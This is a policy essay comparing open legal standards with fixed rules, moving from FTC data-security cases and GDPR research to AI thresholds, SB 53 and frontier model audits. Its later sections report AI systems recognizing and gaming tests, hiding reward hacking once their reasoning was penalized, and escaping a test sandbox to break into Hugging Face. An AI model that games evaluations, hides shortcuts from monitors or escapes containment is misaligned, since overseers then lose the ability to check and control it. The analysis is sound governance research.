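Most American companies outside health care and finance have no federal list of security requirements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has used this test to demand "reasonable" data security.

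The hotel company Wyndham challenged that approach after hackers broke into its network three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, the hackers obtained payment card data from more than 619,000 customers and caused over $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no authority over cybersecurity. It also argued that the agency had never given companies fair notice of what they had to do, which Wyndham said it was entitled to know with "ascertainable certainty".

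In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected both arguments. It held that Wyndham was entitled to fair notice of what the statute meant, but not to a list of specific security practices. The statute required a company to weigh the likely harm to consumers against the cost of better security, and Wyndham could have done that. The FTC alleged that the company stored card data in readable text and failed to use firewalls at critical points. The court added that after the second break-in, Wyndham should certainly have realized a court might find its security inadequate.

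Wyndham then settled and got much of the certainty it had wanted. The settlement required it to pass regular audits of its card security. If it obtained the right certification, the FTC would treat it as complying with the order's main security requirement, which gave this one company a safe harbor in place of an open standard.

LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, had more success in court. An employee had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal data on about 9,300 patients. LabMD argued that the FTC had punished it under a vague test without publishing any security requirements, and that no patient had suffered harm. The FTC ruled against the company and ordered it to adopt a "reasonably designed" security program.

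In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court assumed that LabMD's conduct had been unfair but struck down the FTC's order because it didn't tell LabMD to stop doing anything in particular. If the FTC later accused LabMD of violating the order, each side would bring an expert with a different idea of reasonable security, and the order would give the judge no basis for choosing between them. The judge would then have to invent the requirement while punishing the company for violating it.

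The two decisions are compatible. A statute can require reasonable conduct in general terms, but an order that exposes one company to penalties for contempt has to be more specific. The same could apply to AI if a regulator ordered a developer to maintain "appropriate safeguards" and then asked a court to enforce the order.

The FTC changed its orders after LabMD won. Andrew Smith, who directed its consumer protection bureau, explained in a January 2020 post that new orders required specific safeguards, such as annual staff training, access controls, software patching or encryption, to address the problems in each case. They also required senior executives to certify compliance each year and outside assessors to identify the evidence for their conclusions. Companies still had to maintain a generally adequate security program, so the orders combined specific rules with an open standard.

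Both companies asked for clear requirements only after the FTC had accused them of weak security, and both would have escaped liability if the courts had agreed. Their arguments are therefore poor evidence that they would have welcomed strict rules beforehand.

### A defense for following a framework

Some states now offer companies a choice like the one in HIPAA. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defense against lawsuits that blame a data breach on inadequate security. To qualify, the business must have a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. The law names several, including one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and, for companies that handle card payments, the payment card industry's technical standard. When a framework is revised, the business has a year to conform to the new version.

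The defense is less certain than it looks because, although the list of frameworks is a bright-line rule, whether a program "reasonably conforms" to one is open to argument. The NIST framework mostly describes outcomes, and each organization decides how far to pursue them. A company loses the defense during a lawsuit if the court finds its program inadequate.

Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut's law of the same year protects companies only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses. Texas adopted a version in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, with simpler requirements for the smallest ones. Florida's legislature passed a broader shield in 2024, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it because he thought it could leave people's data less secure.

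There is little direct evidence that these laws have improved security. Courts have had few chances to apply them. Their effect would also be hard to isolate, because insurers and large customers already push companies to adopt the same frameworks. A good study would compare breaches at similar companies in states with and without the defense, but many companies operate in several states.

An older safe harbor gives some reason for doubt. Many state laws require companies to notify people whose data they lose but make an exception for encrypted data. Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker studied American hospitals in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011) and found that publicized data losses did not fall when hospitals adopted encryption, while losses from insiders and missing equipment rose. Perhaps staff became less careful once they thought the data was safe. Losing an encrypted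 laptop does much less harm than losing an unencrypted one, so encryption may still have helped patients.

There is better evidence for the duty to notify people of breaches. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) used the different dates on which states adopted these laws to estimate their effect, and found that they reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%. Notification laws make security failures public and expensive without specifying any security measures.

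### What changed under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, relies heavily on open standards. Companies must take "appropriate" measures to protect personal data, given the risk, the cost and the current state of technology. They may process some data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so, unless people's rights override it. The GDPR also contains bright-line rules, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting many breaches to a regulator. The maximum fine for the most serious violations is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

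Companies had trouble predicting penalties. In July 2019, Britain's data protection regulator announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million over a data breach. In October 2020, it fined the airline £20 million. The pandemic accounted for only £4 million of the reduction.

The first large effects appeared on websites, which use outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics and other services. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the vendors on more than 27,000 popular sites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer vendors for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and a standard index of market concentration rose by 17%. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained the most share.

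A vague law could have pushed websites toward well-known vendors. A website can be liable for what its vendors do with visitors' data, and it can't easily check whether a small vendor's practices are "appropriate", so a well-known one feels safer. By the end of 2018, however, total vendor use and concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels. The legal text hadn't changed, so the rebound suggests that sites had acted out of caution and relaxed when no wave of fines arrived. They may also have needed a few months to arrange new contracts. The effect lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. This is probably the best evidence that uncertainty itself mattered, but it is indirect.

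The effect on apps was larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues analyzed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that new arrivals fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users. The researchers worried more about the missing new apps, since nobody knows in advance which will succeed. They estimated that the GDPR would reduce users' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run.

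It's harder to attribute this to the law's form. A small developer has to pay for privacy notices, handling user requests and legal advice whether the requirements are open or specific, and a detailed checklist might have driven out just as many hobbyists. The study also compares the market before and after the GDPR without a control group of similar apps that the law didn't affect, so Google's changes to its store could have influenced the result.

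*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, has a better comparison group. It uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company to compare its European customers with similar American ones. The GDPR led the European firms to store 26% less data and do 15% less computing, which is what the researchers would expect if the cost of data had risen by 20%. But the law was partly meant to reduce storage, since it forbids companies to collect more personal data than they need. A bright-line limit on storage could have had the same effect.

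Small companies seem to have suffered more overall. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2024), Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared companies by how much their industries sold to the EU. The GDPR reduced profits by about 8% and sales by about 2% at exposed companies. Small technology companies lost nearly twice as much profit as the average, while they found no significant effect on the largest technology companies.

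All four studies measure the effect of the whole GDPR, including its strictness, fines and the work of preparing for it. None compares it with an equally strict law made of bright-line rules. But they do show that an open standard can hurt small firms and help large ones, at least for a while, which counts against the idea that only detailed rules protect incumbents.

### Did vagueness make companies take privacy seriously?

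Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan thought the vague American approach had an unexpected benefit. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom others in the field considered leaders. Nobody could be sure what the FTC would consider unfair next, so these officers tried to anticipate what customers would expect and get involved while their companies were still designing products. They didn't describe their work as following a list of legal requirements. Breach notification laws also helped, because the officers could show senior managers headlines about other companies' failures.

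In a later book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan compared the United States with four European countries. Privacy officers had the most influence in the United States and Germany, which have very different laws. In Spain and France, where companies had to register their data processing with the authorities, privacy work was more about paperwork. The German result suggests that ambiguity in the law wasn't essential to privacy officers' influence. Bamberger and Mulligan also emphasized active regulators, public pressure and a strong community of privacy professionals.

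Ari Waldman interviewed people further down the organization and heard a different account. In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he reported that many engineers and designers had little contact with their companies' privacy officers. They often thought privacy meant giving notice or keeping hackers out, and they made many design decisions without considering it. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he argued that much corporate compliance was symbolic. In his account, companies respond to a vague duty by writing policies, training staff and completing assessments, which regulators and courts then accept as proof of compliance even if the products collect as much data as before. Waldman adapted this argument from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who had found that American courts often treated an employer's anti-discrimination policy as evidence that it didn't discriminate.

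Facebook illustrates his concern. In 2012 the FTC ordered the company to maintain a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an outside firm assess it every two years. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC concluded that the program was working effectively. Its assessment covered a period beginning in February 2015, and in December of that year newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data from Facebook users without their knowledge. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order.

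European consent pop-ups had a similar problem. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, examined common pop-up designs on popular British websites. Only 11.8% of the sites met three basic conditions: visitors had to consent by a clear action, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no boxes could be ticked in advance. The other sites displayed a pop-up, as visitors and regulators would expect, but probably didn't obtain valid consent.

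Both accounts of American companies could be accurate. A vague duty may have given privacy officers more staff and more access to executives without changing what engineers built. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed leaders in the profession, who probably had unusual influence and had reason to think their own work mattered. Waldman interviewed the people who would have had to carry out that work, but they weren't a random sample either, and we can't tell from his interviews how the products would have differed under a more specific law.

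More interviews are unlikely to settle the disagreement. Researchers would have to measure what companies' products do, for example by recording which data a large sample of apps sends to advertisers. The best opportunity would come when a regulator replaces an open duty with a specific requirement for one group of companies but not for a similar group, and enforces both equally. If Bamberger and Mulligan are right, companies under the specific requirement should meet it and then pay less attention to risks it doesn't mention. If Waldman is right, their products should collect less data, because a policy document would no longer be enough to comply. Researchers would therefore also have to measure some risks that the requirement leaves out, or they would miss the effect Bamberger and Mulligan predict.

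## Can a developer meet a fixed rule without making its model safer?

A developer can obey a rule without reducing any danger if the rule is based on something other than the danger itself. Most safety rules are, because nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. Lawmakers instead use a proxy, something easier to observe that usually rises and falls with the risk. Speed is a proxy for dangerous driving, and several AI laws use the number of computing operations used to train a model as a proxy for what it could do.

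LawAI's paper *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses "governance misspecification" to describe a legal rule that relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The idea comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers wanted an AI agent to win a boat race in a video game, but they rewarded it for points. The agent scored more by driving in circles to collect the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into other boats and never finishing the race.

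A misspecified rule can cover too little or too much. In 2011, Nevada passed a law on self-driving cars whose definition accidentally included ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the legislature had to repeal it and start again. For a safety law, covering too little is usually the bigger worry, because it can leave a dangerous model legal.

### Drift and avoidance

Sometimes advances in technology make a rule outdated. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of any computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second, to keep supercomputers away from foreign weapons programs. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and by the end of 2000 the government had raised the limit six times, to 85 billion. By then buyers could link cheap, unrestricted machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the limit no longer had much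 bearing on what a weapons program could compute. The government kept using this measure until 2006.

Sometimes a company or government studies a rule and designs something to fall just outside it. After the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions there. The Soviet Union similarly avoided a 1967 treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons "in orbit" by developing a missile that left its orbital path before completing a full circle.

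Regular updates can deal with drift, but someone avoiding a rule will study each update too. Open standards have an advantage here because they discourage people from inventing edge cases, as *Can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell drift from avoidance, because a developer whose methods have become more efficient and one that stops training just short of a threshold will both report a number below it.

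### Training compute as a proxy

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The requirement targeted models that could, for example, help amateurs make biological weapons, automate cyberattacks or evade human control. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" above 10^25. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model when Biden signed the order, at about 2 × 10^25. The European threshold therefore covered the best existing models, while the American one was meant for the next generation.

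Training compute is a convenient proxy because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, also from LawAI, warns that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that such layered proxies easily stop serving their purpose. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. A capability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2027. A model with that capability would be no less dangerous, but its training compute would fall below the American threshold after one year and the European one after three.

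Something like this has already happened. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), citing a clarification on Twitter, reports that this figure includes training done after the initial training on text.

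Whether a law covers a particular Claude model depends on which computation the law counts. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model below 10^26 operations on Anthropic's figures is probably not a "frontier model" under that law. The recitals to the EU's AI Act, which explain its purpose, also count the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that another model writes.

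A hypothetical developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for initial training, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data. Counting the synthetic data raises the total from 9 × 10^25, just under the American threshold of 10^26, to 1.1 × 10^26, just over it. Whether it is counted makes no difference in the EU, where both totals are far above the threshold of 10^25. Even a model below that threshold could face the EU's stricter duties, since the European Commission can designate it on other grounds. Kaplan's disclosure is therefore a problem mainly for American law.

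SB 53 probably applies to Anthropic. The law covers any company that has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, and Kaplan's "most" implies that some Claude models exceeded it. Anthropic therefore has to publish a safety framework. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for each new or substantially modified frontier model, so Anthropic could legally release a model below the threshold without one, even if the model was more capable than an older one that needed a report. This may not change much in practice, because Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway. The gap matters more for a developer whose models all stay below 10^26, because SB 53 would not apply to it, however capable its models were.

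California's legislators knew that the compute threshold might go out of date, but they made it hard to change. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to SB 53 excluded models below the threshold and took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. The Department of Technology must instead recommend updates to the legislature every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third. For example, Kaplan disclosed that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

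### Other ways to decide who is covered

A law could instead cover models by what they can do. An early version of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That would catch an efficient model, but its developer might not know that the law applied until after training. Such a rule also requires a trustworthy measure of performance. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such measure exists, because the same gain in a benchmark score can reflect a small improvement or a large one. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how, by early 2026, models scored so high on several benchmarks that the results could no longer show what the models were unable to do.

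The early version of SB 1047 covered any model that met either the compute test or the capability test. The final version replaced the capability test with a cost test of $100 million and required a model to meet both tests, so the second test narrowed the bill's coverage instead of widening it. A model that used 10^26 operations but cost $60 million would have been exempt.

A revenue threshold would not cover a company like Safe Superintelligence, an AI startup that raised billions of dollars before it had a product. A threshold for research spending would, but it would not cover a company that built a frontier model cheaply by copying others' methods. A conglomerate could also dispute which of its research counted as AI research.

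Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law regulate the company as a whole instead of individual models. A per-model test handles some dangers poorly, such as those that come from how a company protects its secrets or uses a model it never releases. But regulating companies still requires a threshold to decide which ones the law covers, and spending is the obvious candidate. The law would also have to separate a covered company's dangerous models from its harmless ones, or the company would have to test even harmless models such as a spelling checker.

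Thresholds can be combined, as in Anthropic's June framework, which adds a revenue or spending condition to a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the former White House adviser has objected that a 10^25 cutoff could burden smaller developers and is about 100 times below the compute used by leading models. A revenue or spending condition addresses much of the concern about smaller developers. The claim about leading models is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's disclosure, at least for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

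A newer proposal uses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Loss falls when training methods improve, a change that a count of operations doesn't capture. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore meet a limit on loss alone and still use reinforcement learning to make its model much more capable.

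### What passing a test proves

Suppose the law went further and required every frontier model to pass a test before release. If the test is for a dangerous capability, a pass shows that this version of the model, with the tools and instructions the testers gave it, did not complete enough of the tasks to demonstrate it. One success is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but repeated failures don't prove that it can't, because someone with better tools or more patience might get more out of it.

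If the developer knows the test, it can also raise the score by training the model on it. For example, a law might require a model to refuse 99% of 1,000 published requests for help with weapons. Suppose the model at first refuses 90% of these requests and 90% of similar ones that aren't on the list. After the developer trains it on the published requests, it refuses 99.5% of them but still only 91% of the others. Failures have fallen by 95% on the test but by only 10% on other requests.

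A developer can also pass a fixed test without making its model safer by trying repeatedly. If random variation gives each version of a model a 30% chance of passing, a developer that tests five slightly different versions has an 83% chance of finding at least one that passes, which it can then release. A law can reduce this problem by making developers report every attempt, but it then has to define what counts as an attempt.

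*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a rule that xAI set for itself in August 2025. Its author, Gallagher, writes for The Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of the companies. Under the rule, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, saying the threshold didn't apply to a model meant for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. That could be a coincidence, but it resembles the leases that companies wrote to fall just below the old accounting limit.

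Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, described similar pressure on the people who interpret the tests. When crossing a threshold could force a company to slow down, he wrote, there was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release that model in 2026, but that its process for making such decisions was breaking down.

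A model may also be able to recognize a test, as Volkswagen's engine software could. Developers discuss this problem in their 2026 system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

In a hypothetical example, a regulator thinks before testing that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time. A dangerous model passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognize the test, and behaves like a safe one if it does. The table shows the chance that a model is dangerous after it has passed.

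| How often a dangerous model recognizes the test | Its chance of passing | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 2.3% |
| Half the time | 57.5% | 6.3% |
| Always | 95% | 10% |

In the last row, the regulator has learned nothing from the test. The developer has still complied with the law, perhaps honestly, since it too may not know that its model recognizes tests.

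### A penalty that reduced the wrong thing

Google has measured a case in which training against a proxy made the proxy less useful. The proxy was the reasoning that reasoning models write out before they answer. Researchers read it for signs of "reward hacking", in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning.

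During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone who judged the model by those words would have thought it was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

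This was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But comparing it with another run makes the explanation more convincing. When the training process could not see the model's reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, according to a passage from Google's report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

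If a law allowed a model to mention cheating in no more than 1% of its reasoning, a developer could comply by training the model not to mention it. That would make the remaining cheating harder to catch. Ordinary training toward the legal target could produce this result even if the developer had no bad intentions.

### When is an updated model a new one?

A rule that requires tests for every new model needs a definition of "new". In February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for difficult problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

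When The Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations and found the model safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro, and that the public had used the new model for a week while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. This is plausible but unproven, and Google may also have done adequate tests without publishing them.

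The phrase "material increase in performance" is an open standard, so the dispute shows why somebody might want a bright-line rule, not that such a rule failed. Under SB 1047's final version, a modified frontier model would have counted as a new covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Numbers like these settle most arguments, but a model can also improve without more training if its developer gives it better tools or lets it reason for longer. A developer can also split its training into smaller updates. If the law required new tests after any update that used more than 10% of the original training compute, ten updates of 9% each would add up to 90% without triggering a test.

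Definitions can also determine whether a safeguard applies. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Critics read the company's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for any such model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. It had no robust test for that ability. No outside body could decide which reading was correct before the model's release.

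### One policy for the public and another for the state

Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with levels of risk but no binding measures attached to them. The policy's commitments are more detailed but voluntary.

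This separation lets a developer meet a duty to publish and follow a framework while keeping its most detailed promises outside that duty. As Gallagher argues, an auditor who checked Anthropic against the compliance document would probably find that it had complied, because the document requires little. Making promises enforceable also has the side effect of giving a company a reason to write down only what it is sure it can do, since it can be fined for breaking a commitment.

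But it doesn't show that Anthropic's models became less safe, or that the company ignores its voluntary policy. Anthropic has described that policy as its view of best practice, which can go beyond what the law requires. Companies might publish less ambitious policies if every sentence became a legal obligation. The law also partly covers the voluntary policy, since SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from the voluntary policy a month later, but competition explains that at least as well as SB 53 does.

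### Why use fixed rules anyway?

A rule that misses some dangers can still be worth having, and governments can fix a bad proxy. A year after Nvidia redesigned its chips for China, the Commerce Department banned the new versions too. It waived the usual 30-day wait, so the ban took effect less than a week after the announcement. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that she would restrict any further redesigned chips "the very next day". A threshold is much harder to fix if only a legislature can change it, as in California. LawAI's paper recommends frequent reviews, quick updates and a statement of purpose in the law to help courts interpret the proxy.

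Some rules also hardly rely on a proxy. A developer required to encrypt its model's weights can comply only by encrypting them, which makes stolen copies harder to use. Such rules can leave other weaknesses unaddressed, but a developer can't easily comply without getting at least some of the protection. Compliance without added safety is a much bigger problem when a rule sets a target score, because there may be easier ways to raise the score than making the model safer.

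A breach of a fixed rule is also easier for regulators and injured people to prove. Open standards don't prevent empty compliance either, as Facebook's privacy program showed. A developer required only to do "appropriate testing" could produce many reports without learning much about its model.

Empty compliance may even be harder to notice under an open standard. xAI had published a limit of 50%, so outsiders could see that the model it released with a score of 71.9% exceeded that limit. If the company had promised only that its models would be "appropriately honest", critics would have had no number to compare with the score.

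## Which form produces real evidence of safety?

Meeting xAI's limit on lying would not have shown that its model was safe, because a model can be honest on a benchmark and still help someone break into a bank.

Safety evidence is information that would change a competent outsider's estimate of the harm a model may cause. Four tests help to separate it from other paperwork:

- It bears on the harm in question. A low rate of offensive answers is no evidence about cyberattacks.
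- An outsider can check it, for example by repeating an experiment or reading the original records.
- It could have come out badly for the developer.
- It arrives in time for somebody to act on it. If the developer lets people download the model, that means before release, because nobody can recall the copies.

A favorable result is weak evidence of safety if dangerous models are almost as likely to get one as safe models. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the developer then publishes a report concluding that the risk is acceptable. If 98% of developers with safe models would publish such a report, and 96% of those with dangerous models would too, the regulator's estimate should fall only to 9.8%. In the earlier example of a release test, which a dangerous model had a 20% chance of passing, a pass lowered the same 10% estimate to 2.3%.

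### What California has learned from SB 53

SB 53 is largely meant to produce evidence. Lawmakers risk locking in bad policies if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by researchers from GovAI, the Carnegie Endowment and other organizations, describes the law as a way to ease this dilemma by generating information for later laws.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the act, lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must address. They include how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, protects unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators, and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The act doesn't set a minimum amount of outside testing.

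When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

These reports concern the right harms, and the public ones are published by the time the model is released. But the reports are much harder to check. Outsiders see summaries, and a developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, although it must keep the full version for five years. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers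 and the attorney general's suspicions.

Incident reports should be better evidence, since no developer wants to file one. But SB 53 requires them for only four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
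- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Apart from the clause on deception, an event counts only once it has done serious harm. If a foreign government copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition unless somebody got hurt.

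The definition also left out the best-known incident of 2026. In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The models were taking a cybersecurity test, and Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers. OpenAI announced the break-in even though California officials said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

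The public has seen almost nothing of what developers reported to the state in the law's first year. The act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public-records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary of incidents until 2027. Most of what outsiders learned about compliance in 2026 therefore came from people who investigated it.

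One of them was Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had also criticized xAI. His group compared OpenAI's conduct with the framework the company published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53. There, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. But it published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

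The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and given Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber capability. But that framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face break-in had just demonstrated.

Because OpenAI had made a specific promise, anyone could search its safety reports for the missing tiers without technical skill. But if OpenAI had put Astra in the lowest tier for loss of control, an outsider would have had no simple way to tell whether it belonged there. Requiring developers to keep their published promises is a good way to catch those that skip a step, but it works much less well when a developer does the step carelessly.

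California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, learned more by investigating. He subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued it on November 16. According to the complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of AI agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

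These are allegations, and part of the gap may come from different definitions of losing control. OpenAI responded that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since July, and that every major laboratory had identified the same problem. Still, a law meant to gather evidence should produce a count of such incidents. Bonta sued under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are open standards and much broader than SB 53's list.

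Two days after the lawsuit, California officials recommended wider incident reporting. They also want the state to set baseline safety requirements and to make developers undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are proposals for new legislation, so SB 53's narrow definition still applies.

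### How far can an auditor see?

An independent evaluator can examine what a public summary leaves out, but only if the developer gives it enough access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
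|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, through its interface; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff in several departments | Problems in whatever they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
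| 3 | Several years | All models, including their weights; all relevant staff and decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors put questions to the model and study its answers. They can switch off some of its safety filters to see how it behaves without them. They accept most of the company's statements without checking them. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

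Auditors at level 2 rely much less on the company's word. They repeat a sample of its internal tests, compare its written procedures with what staff describe, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. These checks should catch a company that published only its most favorable results, but probably not one that was training a model in secret.

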